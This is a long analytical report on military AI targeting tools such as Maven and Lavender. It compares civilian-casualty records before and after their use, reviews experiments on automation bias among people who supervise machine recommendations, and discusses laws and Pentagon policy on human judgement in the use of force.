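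Once people had begun to call the aircraft an F-14, they apparently fitted later readings to that belief. Fogarty thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of data might have played a major part. The large screens made the mistake easier because they did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so a sailor had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display. Later analysts have offered another explanation for the reported descent, which is that someone may have looked up the wrong track number. Aegis had given the airliner a new number and reused the old one for a distant American aircraft that was descending.

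Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. The ship broadcast several warnings and got no answer. Rogers also had a recent example of the danger of waiting. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors after the crew failed to defend themselves in time. But the commander of USS Sides, another American ship nearby, watched the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. This suggests that Rogers's crew could have reached a different conclusion from the available data.

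Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and its sensors did measure the airliner's altitude accurately. But the design was part of the failure, because it left a tired sailor to work out from a column of numbers, during a battle, whether the aircraft was climbing. The case is also a reason not to treat more human judgement as a general remedy. A Patriot crew that doubted its display might have saved the Tornado, but the Vincennes crew should have trusted the recorded altitude over their own belief that they were under attack.

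### Causes compared

The table separates the findings of published official inquiries from what officials or journalists have reported. "No evidence" means only that nothing in the accounts described here suggests that cause.

| Case | Bad data | Machine error | Operator trust | Time pressure | Weakened safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab, 2026 | Reported: outdated classification | No evidence | Reported: staff expected Maven to catch stale data | Reported: over 1,000 targets in days | Reported: no civilian-harm review after staff cuts |
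| al-Qaim, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Reported: military could not say whether AI was used |
| Barisha, 2019 | No evidence | No evidence: the vehicle was real | Possible | Likely: raid under way | Unknown |
| Tornado, 2003 | Found: no transponder reply | Found: aircraft classed as a missile | Found: training to trust the system | Found: about one minute | Found: no direct link to headquarters |
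| F/A-18, 2003 | No evidence | Reported: missile that did not exist | Found: reliance on automatic operation | Likely: apparent missile attack | Unknown |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Found: another aircraft's code | Not found, though the display was poor | Not found: crew overlooked correct data | Found: under four minutes | No evidence |

Time pressure is the most consistent factor across these cases, but its source differs. The Patriot crew and Rogers had to decide quickly because they thought something was about to hit them. At Minab, the pressure came from a political decision about when to attack and how many targets to hit on the first day. A government setting its own deadline has far more freedom to wait than a crew that thinks it is under attack.

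The two Patriot cases are the clearest examples of machine error in the narrow sense. In the other cases, a program that had passed every accuracy test could still have contributed to the same disaster. A perfect vehicle detector would have flagged Barakat's car, and a perfect ranking program would have put the Minab site high on the list as long as the database listed it as a naval headquarters.

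These cases show how failures happen, but not how often. They come to light because many people died or because a victim found a persistent reporter. A missile strike on an empty warehouse, based on an equally old database entry, may never lead to an inquiry. The number of mistakes among the targets that American forces hit on the first day in Iran is not public. Even the number of suspected mistakes is disputed. The UN mission also blames the United States for an attack that day on a sports centre in Lamerd, which Central Command denies carrying out.

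Investigators also work backwards from a disaster, which makes each missed warning look more decisive than it did at the time. Hundreds of other targets on that first day probably went through the same rushed planning and the same software, with no civilian-harm review. If the database identified most of them correctly, those conditions alone do not explain why this strike hit a school. Measuring how much each condition raised the risk would require comparing strikes made with and without it, including those that went well. The closest available figure is for the Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in some 41,000 sorties, but it omits near misses in which a crew held its fire.

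## Casualty records before and after AI targeting

Palantir and other supporters of military AI argue that the software reduces civilian harm because better information makes strikes more precise. The disasters at Minab and Barisha can't refute this, because a few terrible mistakes are compatible with fewer deaths overall. Testing the claim requires casualty records for many strikes, with and without the software. A November 2026 study of American strikes in Somalia comes fairly close. It found that civilian deaths roughly tripled in the two years after Maven arrived, but the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes there a few months earlier.

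### The case for precision

Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from air strikes, and The Intercept, an American news site, asked Palantir about Maven. A spokesperson answered that the technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The reply, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), contains no casualty figures. The Israeli army has made a similar claim about its tools in Gaza.

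The American research organisation CNA offers a better argument in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*. The paper proposes using image recognition to monitor the area around a target and send an alert when someone new appears, since forces that fixate on a target may overlook a passer-by. Software could also compare the images used for a damage estimate with newer ones and flag any changes. If a family moved into the house next door after the estimate, the commander would have a chance to delay the strike.

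These programs look for civilians, so they protect bystanders in a way that a program looking for targets doesn't. Knowing where a suspect is can even put more people in danger. In Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia Caused Over 3,300 Civilian*, Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian protection, makes this point about night raids. A suspect may be easier to find at home at night, when his children are probably there too.

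Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, expects AI to do harm because militaries chain flawed algorithms together and people accept the results without corroborating them. Central Command's technology chief, Schuyler Moore, said the benefit of algorithms is speed, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Neither statement is a measurement of harm. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that nobody will know whether AI helps or hurts until the military studies collateral damage empirically.

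### Deaths per strike and the number of strikes

Total civilian deaths equal the number of strikes times the average number of deaths per strike:

D = N × h

The precision claim is about deaths per strike (*h*), but software that finds targets faster also tends to raise the number of strikes (*N*). If *N* grows by a factor *g*, total deaths fall only if *h* falls by a fraction greater than 1 − 1/*g*. With twice as many strikes, *h* has to fall by more than half, and with five times as many, by more than 80 per cent.

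Suppose an air force kills 40 civilians in 100 strikes, or 0.4 per strike. New software cuts the rate to 0.3 and lets the air force carry out 250 strikes in the same period. The average strike now kills a quarter fewer civilians, but the total rises from 40 to 75. An official who cites the lower rate and a critic who cites the higher total are both right.

Supporters could reasonably object that the total is an unfair measure if the extra strikes shorten a war or make a ground assault unnecessary, but that objection needs evidence of what the strikes achieved. There is little such evidence from Somalia. Al Jazeera's Arabic report on the town of Jamame notes that the armed group al-Shabaab still holds large areas after years of American strikes, and that its fighters came within 40 kilometres of the capital in 2025.

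### Somalia before and after Maven

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) combines Airwars' records with Katrina Manson's finding that in December 2017 Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars builds its Somalia records from American military statements, local and international news, social media posts and documents that journalists obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Bot Mutiny reports the study's main figures, and the deaths per strike and the changes are calculated from them.

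| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By this estimate, 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike. To keep the total at 25, American forces would have had to cut deaths per strike by 58 per cent from 0.39.

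The evidence for a higher toll per strike is weaker than the evidence for a higher total. About nine of 64 strikes harmed civilians in the first period, and at least 31 of 153 did in the second. Harmful strikes killed an average of between two and three people in both periods, so the toll per strike rose because a larger share of strikes harmed civilians. Even if the risk of harm had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap this wide between the two shares roughly a quarter of the time.

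The figures therefore do not support the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, and Shabibi reaches the same conclusion. They are only weak evidence that Maven made the strikes more dangerous.

### Why the rise doesn't prove that AI caused it

About three months after Donald Trump first took office in 2017, his administration declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, according to Bot Mutiny, a strike required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, the target also had to pose a threat to the United States, but the declaration let Africa Command attack anyone it deemed a member of al-Shabaab, with less vetting by other agencies. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes too. Any of these changes could raise the number of strikes and the deaths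 per strike, even without AI.

The new rules were in force for roughly the last eight months of the "before" period, so researchers could compare strikes in that period before and after the rule change. Suppose, with an invented split, that American forces killed nine civilians in 32 strikes under the old rules and 16 in 32 strikes between the rule change and Maven's arrival. Deaths per strike would then have risen from 0.28 to 0.50 before Maven arrived, and barely changed afterwards, when the figure was 0.52. If deaths per strike had instead stayed flat until December 2017, Maven or something else that began that winter would be a more likely cause of the rise. Airwars' records are dated, so researchers could make this comparison now, although the numbers would be very small.

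It is also unclear how much the Americans in Somalia used the software. Special operators there disconnected it for a time, so some of the "after" strikes may have had no help from AI. The software was an early image-recognition system, years older than the platform that Palantir now defends. Developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage, so unfamiliar terrain is a less obvious explanation for mistakes than it was in Ukraine. Commanders' attitudes may also have mattered. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars, Shabibi reports.

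The counts are uncertain. Airwars records a minimum and a maximum because sources often disagree about how many people died, and the study uses the minimum. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents that have fair reporting or American confirmation, and at least 244 if all local allegations are included. The study counts 104 deaths in four years across its two periods, so it probably includes some of the weaker reports. If local reporting improved after 2017, or al-Shabaab became better at spreading false claims, that could explain part of the apparent rise. The military's total is no more reliable, since it had confirmed only five deaths in all those years.

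Strikes are also hard to attribute. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* criticises Airwars for inferring an American role whenever Somali officials mention international partners, because other countries also carry out strikes in Somalia. Its main example is an alleged Turkish strike in March 2024, and it leaves open whether such mentions reliably indicated American involvement in earlier years. The criticism therefore weakens a study of 2015 to 2019 only to a limited extent.

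Events after the study's second period also make a simple explanation based on AI less plausible. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* relays an Airwars finding that strikes harming civilians fell by 75 per cent after the start of the pandemic in 2020. According to Common Dreams (2022), by August 2022 Airwars had identified civilian casualties in only one attack under President Biden, and it wasn't certain whether American or Kenyan forces had carried it out. Al Jazeera cites Guardian figures of 219 American strikes in Somalia in Trump's first term, 51 under Biden and 190 since Trump's return. Maven spread through the American military over those years, while the number of strikes fell and then rose as presidents changed.

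A defender of Maven could also argue that without the software, commanders would still have ordered 153 strikes under the looser rules and would have killed more civilians. The casualty records don't rule this out, but they can't settle the question for either side, because that would require comparing the same strikes under the same rules with and without AI.

### Yemen, where harm rose between two campaigns

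Maven was present throughout two American-led campaigns of strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen that differed widely in civilian deaths. Central Command was already using it in the region in early 2024. The Yemen Data Project counts 21 civilians killed in the campaign that ran from January 2024 to January 2025, and at least 238 in the 53 days of Operation Rough Rider in the spring of 2025. The second campaign consisted of 339 American strikes, more than the first. Even if the first had included only 200, deaths per strike would have risen nearly sevenfold, from about 0.1 to 0.7.

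Two attacks account for most of the deaths. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon accepts having killed 80 civilians at the port of Ras Isa and 68 at a detention centre. Most of those killed at the port worked there. Better recognition software would have done little to protect them, because the chosen target was a busy port where workers would be present. Use of Maven grew between the two campaigns, so the comparison doesn't hold AI constant, but the change in the choice of targets is enough to explain much of the difference.

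The Yemen records also show how easily deaths per strike can mislead. Independent recorders are fairly close on deaths during Rough Rider: Mwatana, a Yemeni human rights group, counts 208, Airwars at least 224 and the Yemen Data Project at least 238. Common Dreams gives the Pentagon's total as 153. Strike counts differ far more. The Yemen Data Project counts 339, while Airwars cites more than 1,000, presumably because one count groups bombs that the other lists separately. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a report that puts American air strikes in the period before Rough Rider at 930. Dividing the 21 earlier deaths by 930 and the 238 later ones by 339 would suggest a thirtyfold rise in deaths per strike, but using 1,000 strikes for Rough Rider reduces the rise to about tenfold.

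Some researchers avoid the problem by counting civilians per combatant killed. An investigation supported by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism examined 884 American air operations. It found 2.3 civilians killed for every combatant in the first months of Trump's second term, the highest ratio under any president it covered. Axadle writes that the investigation linked the toll to the rules on who may authorise strikes and how much harm they may accept. But this ratio depends on who counts as a combatant. By August 2022 the Pentagon claimed up to 3,010 militants killed in Somalia and admitted five civilian deaths, or one civilian for about every 600 militants. Using Airwars' estimate at the time of 78 to 153 civilian deaths, the ratio is one civilian for every 20 to 39 militants.

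### What the Gaza records can be compared with

Airwars' *Casualty Recording* lists 1,294 incidents of alleged civilian harm in Gaza since October 2023. Such a list can show where and how civilians died, but it leaves out strikes that hurt nobody, so it can't give deaths per strike by itself. The Israeli army's count of targets hit could serve as the denominator, though one target may take several bombs and a tunnel counts the same as an apartment block. No one outside the army knows which targets came from Lavender or the Gospel.

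Earlier wars in Gaza are the most useful comparison because the army and the territory are the same. United Nations figures put the Palestinian dead at about 2,250 in the 51 days of war in 2014 (44 a day) and about 260 in the 11 days of 2021 (24 a day). The army's AI-based target centre was operating in 2021 but did not exist in 2014. The lower daily toll in 2021 is weak evidence that the tools reduce deaths, because only the 2014 war included a ground invasion.

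Airwars' study of October 2023 counted at least 5,139 civilians killed in the first 25 days of the war, about 206 a day and nearly nine times the daily toll of the 2021 war. The number of targets hit per day had grown at most about fourfold, so deaths per target at least doubled. The true increase was probably larger, because the 2021 figure includes fighters as well as civilians. The army used AI to produce targets in both wars. Between the two wars, commanders raised the number of civilians they would accept killing and extended strikes on family homes to the most junior militants. These changes explain the higher toll per target better than the software does.

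The software still affected *N*, because it supplied many of the names the army targeted in those strikes. We can't tell from the casualty records how many strikes it added, because they don't show how many the army would have made against other kinds of target without it.

### The records that could settle it

To test the precision claim, researchers would need to know for each strike whether AI had flagged the target or checked for civilians, which rules applied, how many deaths the staff expected and how many people died. They would also need records of strikes that commanders called off, because alerts like those CNA proposes would protect civilians by preventing strikes. And they would have to compare similar targets, because commanders may use AI mostly for moving vehicles and rely on older intelligence for buildings. A simple comparison of strikes with and without AI would then measure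 the difference between vehicles and buildings.

The American military doesn't appear to keep all of this. After the al-Qaim strike, which killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI in the targeting, then conceded that the military could not tell. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. Better records should be feasible, since NGA already puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence products. The Pentagon could keep that label in the strike file and require investigators to report it.

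A good study would also need far more strikes than Somalia can provide. If AI cut the share of strikes that harm civilians from 20 to 15 per cent, researchers would need about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change. Airwars lists 302 declared American actions in Somalia since 2007. The campaign in Iran, with 13,000 targets in 38 days, was large enough if some of those targets were processed without AI. A cleaner method would be to introduce a new tool at different headquarters on different dates, under the same rules, and compare those that have it with those that don't yet.

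Public information about civilian harm is shrinking in some places. In 2025, Africa Command stopped sharing information about civilian harm from its strikes, according to Common Dreams. The Pentagon must still give Congress an annual report on civilian casualties. The latest report covers 2025 and ends before the war with Iran. It acknowledges three incidents in Yemen and older deaths in Somalia and Iraq.

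## Experiments on people who supervise machines

Experiments give better evidence than casualty records of why an officer accepts a recommendation, because the researchers know which advice is wrong and can count how often people follow it. The results conflict. American students and online volunteers usually abandoned their own judgement when a robot disagreed with them at random, while Israeli military personnel who used a replica of a real targeting system tended to distrust its recommendations.

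### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. An error of omission may have happened at Minab, where some staff believed that Maven would flag stale intelligence. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people choose their own judgement over a program's output even when they have evidence that the program is more reliable. The paper's example is the crew of the USS Vincennes.

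Trusting software less across the board prevents some wrong strikes but also loses real targets. Suppose a program proposes 100 targets and 90 are right. An officer who accepts them all approves ten wrong strikes. One who rejects half of them at random approves, on average, five wrong strikes but loses 45 real targets. To prevent wrong strikes without losing so many real targets, the officer has to be able to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

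Several conditions make it harder for people to check a machine's recommendations. Checking takes attention, so a busy person may use the recommendation as a shortcut. This is more tempting when the software has a good record. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Time pressure and poor images have a similar effect. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found that people doing an aircraft identification task changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. They also changed their answers slightly more often if they had read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, which suggests that people are more willing to defer when they believe someone else has checked.

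The way advice frames a choice also affects what people choose. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to choose whether to sacrifice soldiers, civilians or a mixture of both in an imaginary war. Saving all the civilians would mean about 6 million deaths in total, and saving all the soldiers about 4 million. With these facts unchanged throughout, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice when the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again when the adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths.

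Twenty of the 41 cadets advised by the robot changed their minds, as did 10 of the 21 advised by the human, so this influence was not unique to machines. No group reconsidered the choice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds simply because they were asked again.

### Random advice from a robot

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission with 12 rounds. In each round, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds apiece, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

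A robot then agreed or disagreed with them. It had told participants that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the final decision was theirs. In fact it analysed nothing and disagreed in half the rounds, regardless of who was right. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they had been correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths.

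| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 American adults |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first answer in deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

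In the rounds where the robot disagreed, the online participants did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. People almost always kept their answers when the robot agreed, so accuracy across all 12 rounds fell by about half as much as in the rounds with disagreement, roughly 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students responded similarly to a life-sized machine in the room and to a projection of it. Online, people changed their answers in 68 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid robot and 65 per cent with a plain device that only displayed text. People's own uncertainty mattered more. Students who changed their answers had rated their confidence at 49 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept them. Agreement from the machine was also misleading, raising confidence by about 16 points although it carried no information.

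Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust AI. The results show that people will follow a useless adviser, but not that the participants were foolish. Someone who thinks their own answer is barely more likely to be right than a coin toss, and who believes the robot can analyse the image, has good reason to switch. The researchers suggest that participants might have realised the robot was faulty because it disagreed half the time. But two independent judges who are each right 72 per cent of the time would disagree in about five rounds out of 12, and this robot disagreed in six, a difference nobody could have detected in so short a task.

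The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show whether people deferred to the robot because it was a machine or would have deferred to any partner who seemed competent.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn did make that comparison, in a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by a few visible features and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

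After most answers, an adviser recommended an identification that was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer. The study described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and either extensively tested or still in testing. People followed the extensively tested human most readily, but when the adviser was still in testing, they followed the AI more readily than the human.

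Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, including rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. Because the advice was random, it contradicted them about half the time, so they may have changed their answer in up to 46 per cent of disagreements, which is closer to Holbrook and colleagues' 58 to 67 per cent.

The main finding is that people with some background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after advice from it. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's factual knowledge, familiarity and practical experience into one index. The chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for people at the top. People with more background also tended to trust AI more in general, so dislike of AI does not explain why the most knowledgeable followed its advice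 least. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, and that people learn its limits as they gain more knowledge.

The curve is uncertain at the top, because only 25 of the participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer also isn't always automation bias, because good advice can lead a person to correct a mistake. The clearer evidence of better judgement comes from people who had done poorly in practice. When those with little background changed an answer, they were right about half the time, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most background.

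### Cadets, officers and Israeli military personnel

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, where careful looking could reveal the right answer, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians treated the two almost alike.

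Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, whereas the civilians got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. A difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but cadets choose to apply to West Point and the academy selects among applicants, so the training may not be the cause.

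The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably exaggerates algorithm aversion. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right, received matching AI advice and kept the answer, and these rounds could make up most of the 45 per cent.

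Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes the two experiments closest to real targeting. Researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision support system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong algorithm aversion instead of automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

This is important evidence against the idea that military users accept every recommendation on the screen. But a person who refuses to bomb a house full of civilians may be objecting to the deaths rather than the software. Holbrook and colleagues saw a similar reluctance even among students, who were less willing to give up a judgement that a site held civilians than one that it held enemies.

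Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed serving American officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. The survey measured attitudes, which are a weak guide to whether an officer would notice a wrong target at the end of a shift.

### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force held three trials, called DASH, in which software helped people plan military operations. The Air Force claimed that in the first trial the software made planning seven times as fast and made no more mistakes than people did. The next two trials produced more detailed figures.

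| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match aircraft and weapons to targets | Plan responses to varied problems, such as protecting a drifting ship |
| People without AI | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable |
| Software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under one minute; 97% viable for the best tool |

In DASH 2 the software produced plans 400 times as fast as people, but Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said that not all of the plans would work. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the errors were subtle and so harder to catch. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives Claude's example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The official account, Henley's *Air Force Experiments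 With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), described accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both descriptions can be true, because people under pressure also produce many bad plans.

Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid. At that rate, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be faulty. An officer would need 100 hours to check all 6,000 at a minute each, but commanders don't need to check every one. If an officer picks three at random, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one is valid, but he still has to recognise a valid one.

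The DASH 3 figures in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) compare the best machine with typical people. The conditions also favoured the software. The project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but the company with the best tool had reformatted all the data to suit its software. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

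The score of 97 per cent also does not show that developers had fixed the problem with cloud, because the simulation could not fully include weather. Staff instead introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

The trials are better evidence about planning than about supervision, because the published results don't include how many bad plans the operators caught. Henley reports that operators trusted the tools more as they used them. One lieutenant, initially a sceptic, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and said this increased her trust. That trust is reasonable if she treats the outputs as first drafts to correct, but it would be dangerous if it led her to stop checking for what they get wrong or leave out.

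### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

The participants in these experiments knew that nobody would die. Real deaths might make people more careful, as the Israeli results on collateral damage suggest, but fear can also make them more likely to follow the machine's advice, as it may have done with the Patriot crew who thought a missile was heading for their radar. The students and volunteers also lacked an analyst's experience. In Holbrook and colleagues' task, participants could not look at the evidence again, whereas an analyst can often reopen an image or ask for another.

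Other differences suggest that experiments understate automation bias. A session of ten or 12 rounds is too short for people to get very tired, or to grow careless after a long run of correct answers. In Gaza, according to B., officers dropped their fuller checks once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time, which fits the research on reliable software. Participants also gave their own answers before they heard any advice, whereas users of Lavender or Maven see the software's proposal first, so they may never form an independent opinion.

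Experiments on individuals also leave out the influence of their superiors. Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not a biased operator. They also think that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds in Gaza were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. Whether or not they are right, an Israeli officer could distrust a recommendation in an experiment and still approve a similar one in a war because his commander wanted more targets. The Israeli experiments therefore don't refute the officers' testimony, but they make it less likely that a natural tendency to obey computers explains all of it.

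### Remedies

In the Israeli experiments, adding features that explained the software's recommendations reduced algorithm aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Reducing aversion helps when the software is right, but explanations can also make a wrong target more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

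Holbrook and colleagues suggest measures that make people think before they accept advice, such as time to deliberate before the recommendation appears or software that gives its recommendation only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but Holbrook and colleagues did not test them on targeting. Their own results give some reason to doubt the measures would work there, because forming an opinion first is little protection for a person who has no good evidence for it. Participants recorded an answer and a confidence rating before the robot spoke, and they still gave way most of the time.

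None of these experiments tested longer reviews, written reasons, hidden confidence scores or a second reviewer. A longer review is of little use if the analyst has no other source to consult, and written reasons can become stock phrases that people paste into every file. Hiding the score stops an officer from deferring to a high number, but it also removes useful information if the score is well calibrated. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved the target may check it less carefully.

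Armies could test these measures in exercises without putting anyone at risk. Organisers could plant wrong targets among the software's proposals, assign teams at random to different review procedures, and count how many wrong targets each team catches and how many real ones it rejects. With about 150 planted errors under each procedure, an exercise would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 75 per cent in the share of errors caught.

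## Laws and policies that rely on human judgement

Most rules on military AI rely on a person to make or supervise the decision to attack, although experiments show that people follow some wrong recommendations and reject some good ones. Autonomous weapons are the subject of dedicated talks in Geneva and a dedicated Pentagon directive, while decision support systems fall mainly under the general law of war, which applies to an attack regardless of how the attacker found the target.

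### Why Lavender and Maven fall outside most proposed bans

The proposed bans cover autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, defines them as systems that select and engage targets through sensor processing rather than human input. A person still approves each attack that starts from a Lavender name or a Maven detection, so neither system fits the definition, even if the approval is brief. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) likewise classifies Lavender and the Gospel as targeting support and warns against confusing them with autonomous weapons.

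Whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. The category includes a naval gun that fires at incoming missiles without approval, but not a program that marks 37,000 people as suspected militants. Still, the category is easier to write into a treaty than a rule against software that influences an officer's choice of target, because that rule would also have to cover search engines and spreadsheets.

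The bans do not cover Lavender and Maven, but the law of war still governs their use. An officer who skips feasible checks violates the duty to take precautions, whether the target's name came from a program or an informant. But the law sets no minimum review time or maximum error rate for targeting software. Anyone trying to prove a violation must usually do so after the attack, using records that the attacking army holds.

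CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system itself. That would bring Maven's targeting tools under weapons rules. Regulators would have to apply those rules to particular functions of Maven, because Marines also use it for routine reports.

### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. Its latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for some autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding.

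The directive binds the Pentagon, but it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023). Horowitz ran the responsible Pentagon office at the time and later co-wrote the study of West Point cadets.

The phrase "appropriate" levels of human judgement is deliberately vague. In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, cited by Just Security, the United States explained that the right level varies with the circumstances. This flexibility is reasonable, since a crew defending a ship from a missile has less time than staff planning a strike on a building. But it gives outsiders no minimum standard to hold a commander to.

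The directive's categories also become unclear in combat. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, they may no longer be attacking the group that the commander selected. The weapon may have changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous in flight, without any change to its software.

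A force can also restrict a weapon by policy alone. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operator must approve each attack, so the drone is semi-autonomous in use. A later order could remove that requirement, as the Azov unit's practice in Ukraine suggests.

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete it and required a review of the directive every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised version appears to be public. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may remain secret.

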